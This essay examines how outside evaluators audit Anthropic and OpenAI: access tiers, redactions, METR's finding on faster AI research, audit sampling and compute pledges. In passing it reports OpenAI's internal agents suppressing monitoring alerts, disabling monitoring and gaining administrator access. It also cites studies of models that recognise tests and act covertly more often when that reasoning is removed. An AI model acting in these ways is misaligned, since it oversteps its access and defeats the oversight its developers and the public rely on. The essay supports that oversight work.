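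METR's own inquiry into the incidents was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and said employees could share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR's *Updates* (2026), a list of its publications that runs to 5 November, includes no report on the inquiry and nothing from the six employees who began working inside Anthropic in October, but the list is incomplete and the inquiry may have been extended.

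### Eleven weeks on the pace of Anthropic's research

METR's other work at Anthropic that autumn varied widely in depth. For a summary published in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days but did not check whether the company was complying with its own safety policy. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions.

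In a third project, which went much further, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from mid-August to late October. Anthropic has set a warning threshold for this speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

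METR received test scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains its AI, and it interviewed the people who build it. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was a combined index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

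In interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with research moving only twice as fast. Employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them, or finishing many more small tasks while the larger ones still take time.

Including the scores for three unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. METR did not discover these scores, which Anthropic already had, but the public had no other way to learn of them.

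METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who had read her colleagues' report, wrote that it seemed the threshold had been crossed.

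Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. The team's best guess was 80%, but outsiders can't see why some members might have preferred another number.

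Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because a faster race would increase the danger METR was warning about, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Another evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details.

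McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis and new security measures. Within days, however, Anthropic published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and again decided that the threshold had not been reached. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not be confident of this after METR's findings. Anthropic was not flatly contradicting METR, which had called a crossing plausible but not certain. But a plausible crossing ought to count for a lot, because a warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anyone is certain.

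### How far a few reviewers can reach

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to reviewers by correcting documents, handing over more data and repeating searches. No review is publicly known to have made a company cancel a launch or a training run. This is roughly what one would expect when reviewers can only ask, comment and publish. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold is the hardest test of reviewers' influence so far, because agreeing with METR could have obliged the company to speed up expensive precautions.

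Small teams do best with a narrow subject, where they can learn a lot in a few weeks. METR lists two projects in which outsiders stress-tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. One person worked on the first and two on the second, for three weeks each, and both projects revealed several new flaws.

It is much harder for a few people to establish that nothing else has gone wrong. If reviewers read 300 transcripts chosen at random and find no problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the transcripts contain one. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, and 1% of those would be 92,000. Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare incidents, and reviewers have to rely on a search by AI or on the company's own account.

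Reviewers can at least test the search. Anthropic's large search found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is encouraging but proves little, because a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four one time in 16. Reviewers could plant 50 realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. This wouldn't reveal records that the company had left out of the search, which is how Anthropic missed the January incident. To find those, reviewers would need a separate list of every test the company had run, so they could pick some at random and ask for the transcripts.

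## How much access AI companies grant, and what they withhold

METR's reviewers depended on what each company chose to give them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much more. Amodei wanted evaluators to have employee-level access and the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access", and a few days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

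The two promises differed slightly from the start, because OpenAI added that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that the company could protect sensitive information. An OpenAI researcher who notices something odd in a training run can usually look into it without negotiating first. Outsiders who have to specify their questions beforehand lose much of what makes an employee's access valuable.

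### Bargaining over publication

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from September that calls for evaluators to have broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. In early October, the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Reuters saw one contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so such a clause gives the company close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

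Anthropic had begun making concessions in its talks with some evaluators by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the talks. Reuters published its story after that date, so the publicity can't explain them. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but a right to comment on drafts would be enough to correct those. A right of approval also lets the company block an accurate report. And if new evaluators earn more freedom by getting on well with the company, they have a reason to keep their early reports mild.

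OpenAI said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wants outside evaluators to see more than the public can. Some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators are to study it and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself.

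Anthropic is sorting outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freer publication after its current review, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them publicly. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also receive employee-like access. Only METR has reached this tier, Infobae reports.

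METR's six staff use tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

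The best feature of these terms is that an Anthropic employee can assume a subject is open to METR unless it falls into one of the three excluded categories. The employee doesn't have to ask permission for each conversation.

Enforceable agreements also separate the six from the rest of METR's staff. This reduces the risk of leaks, but their colleagues can't check the team's work because they can't see the evidence. The separation presumably stops the team from comparing findings with METR's people at OpenAI, too.

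Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The lowest tier excludes freedom to publish by design. This is tolerable for a trial period, as long as readers know that any report from this tier was published with the company's permission.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI does the opposite by default and gives each assessor only what its agreement lists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduces the four assessors and adds protocols on subjects such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

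Apollo Research has the broadest task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls:

- Does training reward it?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses models internally?
- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

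Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI will provide selected models, intermediate versions saved during training, training data and records from its monitoring systems. It may withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones reports.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

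Attestation keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, and it makes the company answerable for a statement that an employee made informally. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo has to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If only five people on the approved list could have known, asking OpenAI may identify the engineer. Apollo would do better to look for records first and ask for attestation only when it finds none.

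METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

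Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published terms. It describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see selected tests, a large number of old transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

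Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is the most damaging restriction in any of the agreements, because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Transluce's unredacted findings will at least go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release.

Goodfire will have "deep access" to models and systems, in its own words, to monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour.

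The table sets the terms of both companies side by side.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (Anthropic, lowest tier) | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No employee-like access | No approval needed; the evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
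| METR (Anthropic, highest tier) | Internal tools and systems, and conversations with staff | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories |
| Apollo (OpenAI) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months; approved interviewees | Two reports after redactions; staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
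| METR (OpenAI) | Samples and records from one training run | Narrower than METR's proposal | After redactions |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | A handful of models, selected tests and old transcripts | Six weeks; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | After redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings |

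### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators could learn from it what staff worried about before anyone wrote a polished report, and whom to ask about those worries.

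OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro, OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

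I think the critics are right about the pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and it had no reason to understate it. OpenAI could still keep the pledge later. It and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information would let an assessor judge those decisions as well as the tests, which none of the present agreements allows.

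### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with that person. The Free Press Journal names the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the attack. The inquiry reportedly followed a press article about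 Astra describing a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three deny leaking anything and told the Journal they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that when the three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, OpenAI defended its decision and called their conduct a "breach of trust".

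Outsiders can't tell who is right. People who care about security often use disappearing messages, which can also hide a leak. But whoever is right, the dismissals probably make evaluators' work harder. Wang said she worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't know what is safe to say, so the cautious choice is to say nothing. OpenAI could partly fix this by listing in writing what staff may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

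### Who pays the evaluators, and what else they sell

Accenture's ties to Anthropic show how hard Anthropic's own standard of independence is to meet. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in a company they assess and, in Infobae's summary, should be financially and operationally independent of it. Accenture takes a fee from Anthropic and shares a business group with it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

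Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work, has a reputation to protect. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But if Faculty's team embarrassed Anthropic, Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee. Accenture's expertise may still be useful for testing models and safeguards, so Anthropic could keep the company as a contractor but stop counting it as an independent evaluator.

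Goodfire has a different conflict. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI might try again.

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid most financial dependence on AI companies if someone else pays. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Donors have their own interests, which evaluators should disclose. But dependence on access is the harder problem, because a company can end an evaluator's access over a report it dislikes, which a donor can't do. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose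 the auditor as well as who paid, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators.

### Which secrets justify a closed door

A company can withhold information from the public and still share it with an evaluator. Its reasons for secrecy vary widely in whether they justify withholding information from the public, from evaluators, or from both.

**Trade secrets.** A trade secret generally keeps its legal protection when the owner shows it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. Secrecy can therefore justify redacting a training method from a report, but it is a poor reason to hide the method from the person writing the report. Model architecture is a harder case. Anthropic excludes it because it has a high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal, and a rival might need only a short description to copy a new design. But the three dismissed researchers were worried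 about architecture, since a new one could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't ask about it may learn too late that a model's written reasoning no longer reveals much. The company could at least answer specific questions, such as whether a new model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than the last one did.

Evaluators work for several developers and can't forget one developer's ideas when they work for another, so secrets could leak to rivals. This risk justifies limiting which individuals see a secret, for example through METR's separated team or a cooling-off period, but it doesn't justify withholding the secret from all evaluators. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once should apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, because there are few good evaluation organisations and a ban on them would soon leave none available.

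**Security.** Evaluators can be an easier target for hackers than the companies they visit. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents are a strong reason not to send evaluators copies of model weights or unpublished vulnerabilities, but they do little to justify barring evaluators from examining these on the company's premises. Evaluators can wait to publish findings about a flaw until the company has fixed it. A company can also withhold passwords and the details of its security cameras, since few evaluators need them.

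**Customer data.** Customers did not agree to let outside evaluators read their conversations, some of which are about their health or their clients. Companies can reasonably withhold these conversations, at least where they identify a person. But this leaves a gap in oversight, because the conversations show how people misuse a model and whether the safeguards work. Companies should therefore give evaluators counts, samples stripped of identifying details, or the results of searches the evaluators designed.

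**Legal privilege** is the best reason to stop an evaluator from seeing something. In American law, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and its opponents in court may then obtain the document. California's lawsuit makes that a practical worry for OpenAI. But privilege protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a filter failed, the evaluator may have no right to the message but can still ask whether the filter failed. A company could abuse the exception by copying its lawyers into every discussion of safety. Privilege can also cover a lot of useful material, as Apple showed when it refused to give its monitor its antitrust risk study.

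Of these five, only privilege and identifiable customer data justify a general rule against letting assessors see material. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo adds "technical infeasibility" as a reason. This is sometimes true, since a company may not have kept a record or may need weeks to extract it. But it is also an easy excuse, so an assessor should ask for an engineer's explanation each time.

### Remedies

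The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to read on the company's computers in its offices and take home only notes that the company has checked for secrets. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already provide equipment and workspace. The company can record which files the evaluator opens. This deters leaks but also shows the company where the evaluator is looking. The company could reduce this problem by giving the logs to its security team rather than to the people under review.

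Narrow redaction categories are important. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Evaluators embed themselves to learn what isn't public, so the second category could cover nearly all the evidence in a report. Apollo's terms are somewhat better. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Anthropic's closed list of categories is better still, because readers of METR's report can check each redaction against the list, and Anthropic can't add a new reason after seeing the findings.

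Publishing a company's refusals discourages it from withholding information. If an evaluator makes 40 requests, receives 31 items, and publishes the nine refusals with the company's reason for each, readers can judge how far to trust the conclusions, and they would notice if all nine concerned the same model. American courts similarly require a party that withholds privileged documents to describe each one well enough for its opponent to challenge the claim. However, a company can hide a document without refusing a request if evaluators don't know the document exists, so they also need an index of what exists, or access to the company's Slack.

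An evaluator can sometimes use a program to analyze data that it shouldn't see itself. Suppose it wants to know how often a safety filter let a dangerous request through. It writes a program that searches customers' conversations and counts the failures. The company checks that the program can output only the total. A secure enclave then runs the program and certifies that it produced the answer unaltered. An enclave can also hide the evaluator's questions from the company, as in AVERI's August trial with Google, so that the company can't prepare the model for the test. This method works for questions with a precise answer, but it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to ask. It also can't show that the company put all the conversations into the enclave.

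### How much access an audit needs

Researchers have begun to measure how much each kind of access helps an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's internal workings, the number of questions or transcripts available, and the size of the auditor's own AI. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, then compared how well the probes performed.

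In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. More access to the model's internals reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger collection of questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. The small gain from access makes sense because the model's answers already contain the information that a test for bias needs.

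In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe given only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of questions. It improved only when it was also given the model's raw numerical scores and the layers of calculation behind them, which are harder to fake consistently. So if a company might cheat, an auditor can't make up for limited access by collecting more data.

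The probes in the remaining task had to decide whether a large language model was lying. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised a probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, which scored 0.90. A probe with that layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. This suggests a useful compromise in which a company shows an auditor one layer's activity and keeps most of the model's workings private. One of the four models, Mistral, kept gaining from deeper layers, so the compromise would need testing on each new model.

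The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access lowered the score further. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. A real auditor would face unfamiliar lies most of the time, so the high scores overstate how well the probes would work in an audit. The models were also smaller than frontier ones. The experiments can help settle arguments about access to model internals, but they did not cover access to staff or to company records such as Slack messages.

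Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, makes a separate case for access to models' internals, based on the fact that some models notice when they are being tested. In an experiment it describes on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers deleted the passages of reasoning in which the model recognised a test, and the share of cases in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only ask questions and read answers would have seen the better behaviour and could not have run the experiment, which required editing the model's reasoning.

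Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, although it wrote this down in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to see models' raw reasoning and internal activity, test versions with weaker safeguards, and be able to retrain a model or suppress its awareness of being tested. It suggests isolated environments to protect trade secrets but leaves their design to later research. Apollo would benefit commercially from such access, but the experiments support its argument well.

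OpenAI gives some outside evaluators access to its models' reasoning. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have used this reasoning in their evaluations since GPT-5. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had a motive to do badly on purpose but still answered correctly. However, in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Without the reasoning, Apollo would have reported the reassuring result with no reason to doubt it.

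Apollo also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get whatever kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is easy to apply because developers describe many of their methods when they release a model. But parity alone would give a company that dislikes scrutiny a reason not to run intrusive tests itself, so Apollo is right to ask for a fixed minimum of access as well.

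## Checking an AI company's budget, computing power and transfers

The evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cover models and the tests the companies run on them. Whether a company spent what it promised on safety, or moved a valuable asset to a partner, is a more ordinary question, and accountants have long answered similar ones. To answer it, a supervisor has to see transfers but doesn't need the power to stop them. Gilbert's committee had that power over money leaving Germany in the 1920s.

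### What each record can prove

An AI company already keeps most of the records a supervisor would want, because it has to pay its bills, divide scarce chips among its teams and protect its models from theft.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and budgets | What each department planned to spend and did spend | Whether the company charged each cost to the right department |
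| Cloud invoices | How much computing the company rented, from whom and at what price | What the company used it for, or what it ran on its own chips |
| Job logs | Which team ran a job, on which chips and for how long | The job's real purpose, or any job that bypassed the logging system |
| Contracts for asset sales | What the company sold, to whom and for how much | Side agreements, or whether the price was fair |
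| Payments to related parties (subsidiaries, investors, directors' other firms) | Money that went to someone with a known tie to the company | Ties that nobody disclosed |
| Logs of model files leaving a secure system | When a file left, from whose account and where it went | A copy that left by another route |

A supervisor learns more from a company's records by comparing them than by reading each one alone. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute and divides the bill among its departments by headcount. The accounts would show $100 million of compute for a safety department with 10% of the staff, even if it used only 2% of the chips' time, worth $20 million. The accounts would follow the company's own rules, so the supervisor would need the job logs to notice the difference.

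To check payments between related parties, a supervisor needs the contract as well as the ledger. If a developer licenses a model to its own subsidiary for $1 million, the ledger shows a small, unremarkable sum. The supervisor has to read the contract to learn that the subsidiary may now sell the model worldwide.

Model weights are very large files, so a log of outgoing data has a good chance of revealing a copy sent over the network. The log is much less useful for catching an employee who copies the weights onto a storage drive. It also doesn't reveal when a company lets a partner use a model remotely, because no file is transferred.

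An AI company's own models may interfere with its logs. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. During the Hugging Face incident, agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. A supervisor should therefore ask the company to keep its logs on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let any person or AI change old ones.

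### The pledge of 20%

The size of OpenAI's compute pledge for safety depends on which compute is counted. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this. People often shorten the pledge to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would be a much bigger promise.

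When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work went further, telling Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had broken its pledge by never giving the team the promised compute. Altman reaffirmed the pledge, but that didn't settle whether OpenAI had kept it.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which fixed the amount on the day of the announcement. The industry grows so fast that such a commitment soon becomes a small share of a company's compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that day, it had committed 20 to the problem. Once its capacity reached 500 units, those 20 would be only 4% of the total, and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise.

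The pledge is also vague about who should get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. If the team used six units and other teams used 14 on work the company called alignment, the same records would support four different answers.

| What counts as safety work | Share of the 100 units secured in 2023 | Share of the 500 units available later |
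|---|---|---|
| The dedicated team's 6 units | 6% | 1.2% |
| All 20 units that the company calls alignment | 20% | 4% |

Of these figures, only the one that best fits OpenAI's wording meets the 20% target. So OpenAI could have kept its pledge as worded without giving Leike's team the compute it expected.

The pledge also sets no amount for any single year of the four-year period, which runs until July 2027. An auditor who found in May 2024 that the work had received almost nothing could have warned that OpenAI was far behind, but OpenAI could have replied that it would catch up later.

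A pledge that outsiders could check would set a share of the computing power used each quarter and list the projects that count toward it. It would also have to adjust for chip quality. For example, a company might have 20 old chips and 80 new ones that each do three times as much work. If it gives the safety team all the old ones, the team has 20% of the chips but less than 8% of the computing power.

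Even with good definitions, someone has to check the labels, because work that makes a chatbot more polite could pass as safety research. Suppose a company's logs show 20% of its compute labeled as safety research. A supervisor picks 100 of these jobs at random, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, then reads the code and talks to the engineers who ran them. If 30 are ordinary product work, the true share is nearer 14%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 16%. That is precise enough to settle most arguments about a pledge on safety compute, and the supervisor doesn't have to tell the company which jobs to run.

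### Samples, and what they miss

The same method works for transfers. Suppose a company records 1,000 transfers of money, compute or model files in a year and misreports ten of them. A supervisor who picks 200 at random and checks each against the original documents has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Each misreported transfer has an 80% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is roughly 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%.

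With 50 checks, the supervisor would find a misreport about 40% of the time, and would need about 260 checks to reach 95%. These odds depend heavily on there being ten misreports. If there were just one, the supervisor would miss it 80% of the time with 200 checks, even if it were the largest transfer of the year.

It makes sense to check all the largest transfers and sample the rest. If the supervisor spends 20 of the 200 checks on the 20 largest transfers, and all ten misreports are among the other 980, the chance of finding at least one falls only from 89% to 87%. In exchange, the supervisor is certain to check any misreported transfer among the 20 largest.

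These figures assume that a check always exposes a misreport. If a check exposes one only half the time, perhaps because someone forged the contract too, the 89% falls to about 65%. As in the inspection game, better access to the evidence can help as much as more frequent checks.

Sampling cannot reveal a transfer that the company never recorded. The supervisor could check all 1,000 entries, find them all accurate, and still miss ten payments made through an unlisted account. JPMorgan's regulator had this problem when the bank left an entire portfolio out of its routine reports.

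A supervisor can find payments missing from a company's ledger by comparing it with a list that somebody else keeps. If the company's banks report 1,012 payments and its ledger contains 1,000, the supervisor can ask about the missing 12. The banks have to send their lists directly to the supervisor, since a company that hides payments could also edit a bank statement. The supervisor can also look for payments that appear only in the ledger, which may be fictitious. A company might invent such a payment to appear to meet a promise to spend a certain amount on safety.

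Cloud providers and chip suppliers can do the same for compute. If suppliers delivered 10,000 chips, the company has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 5.4 million, the chips were idle, broken or running unlogged jobs for the other 1.8 million. Idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, so the power company's meter readings would help the supervisor tell idle time from unlogged jobs. A small secret project could still go unnoticed among the normal variations, but a very large training run would be hard to conceal.

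Matching a company's records against those of its banks and suppliers can still miss some deals. The supervisor must know which banks and suppliers to ask, and a company could route a deal through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. Swaps that involve no money, such as a developer giving a partner access to a model in return for chips, are even harder to trace. A cloud provider is also not a neutral source if it has invested in the developer. To keep other customers' business private, a supplier should send only its records of dealings with the company under review.

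Private computation might ease some of these worries. The company and its suppliers could put their lists into a secure enclave, where a program would compare them and reveal only the entries that don't match. AVERI's trial with Google doesn't show that this would work, because it involved putting questions to a model rather than comparing ledgers and job logs.

A supervisor could also check what a training run did by repeating part of it. Developers usually save intermediate versions of a model during training. The supervisor would choose a random interval between two consecutive saved versions, rerun it with the recorded data and settings, and check that the result is close to the later version. If a run has 1,000 equal intervals, repeating five of them takes 0.5% of the original compute. The results may not match exactly because machines round numbers slightly differently, so the supervisor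 needs to allow some tolerance, and a clever cheat would try to stay within it. A successful repetition supports the company's account of that run but doesn't rule out another run elsewhere.

In practice, outside checks of compute have been much more modest. In its 2025 review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective training compute had grown. With suppliers' records, METR could have checked only part of those estimates, because "effective" compute also counts efficiency improvements.

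### What two attorneys general may see at OpenAI

California and Delaware have continuing rights to information about OpenAI under charity law, because a nonprofit controls the company. California's attorney general protects charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

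The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior members of OpenAI to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a committee of its nonprofit's board to be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. This could include spending and compute, but the agreement doesn't mention either, so the office would have to know what to ask for.

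The attorney general must also receive at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a significant reduction in the rights of the special shares through which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

These notice terms are strong. OpenAI has to include all the material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as notice. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so a small state office could afford to examine a complicated deal.

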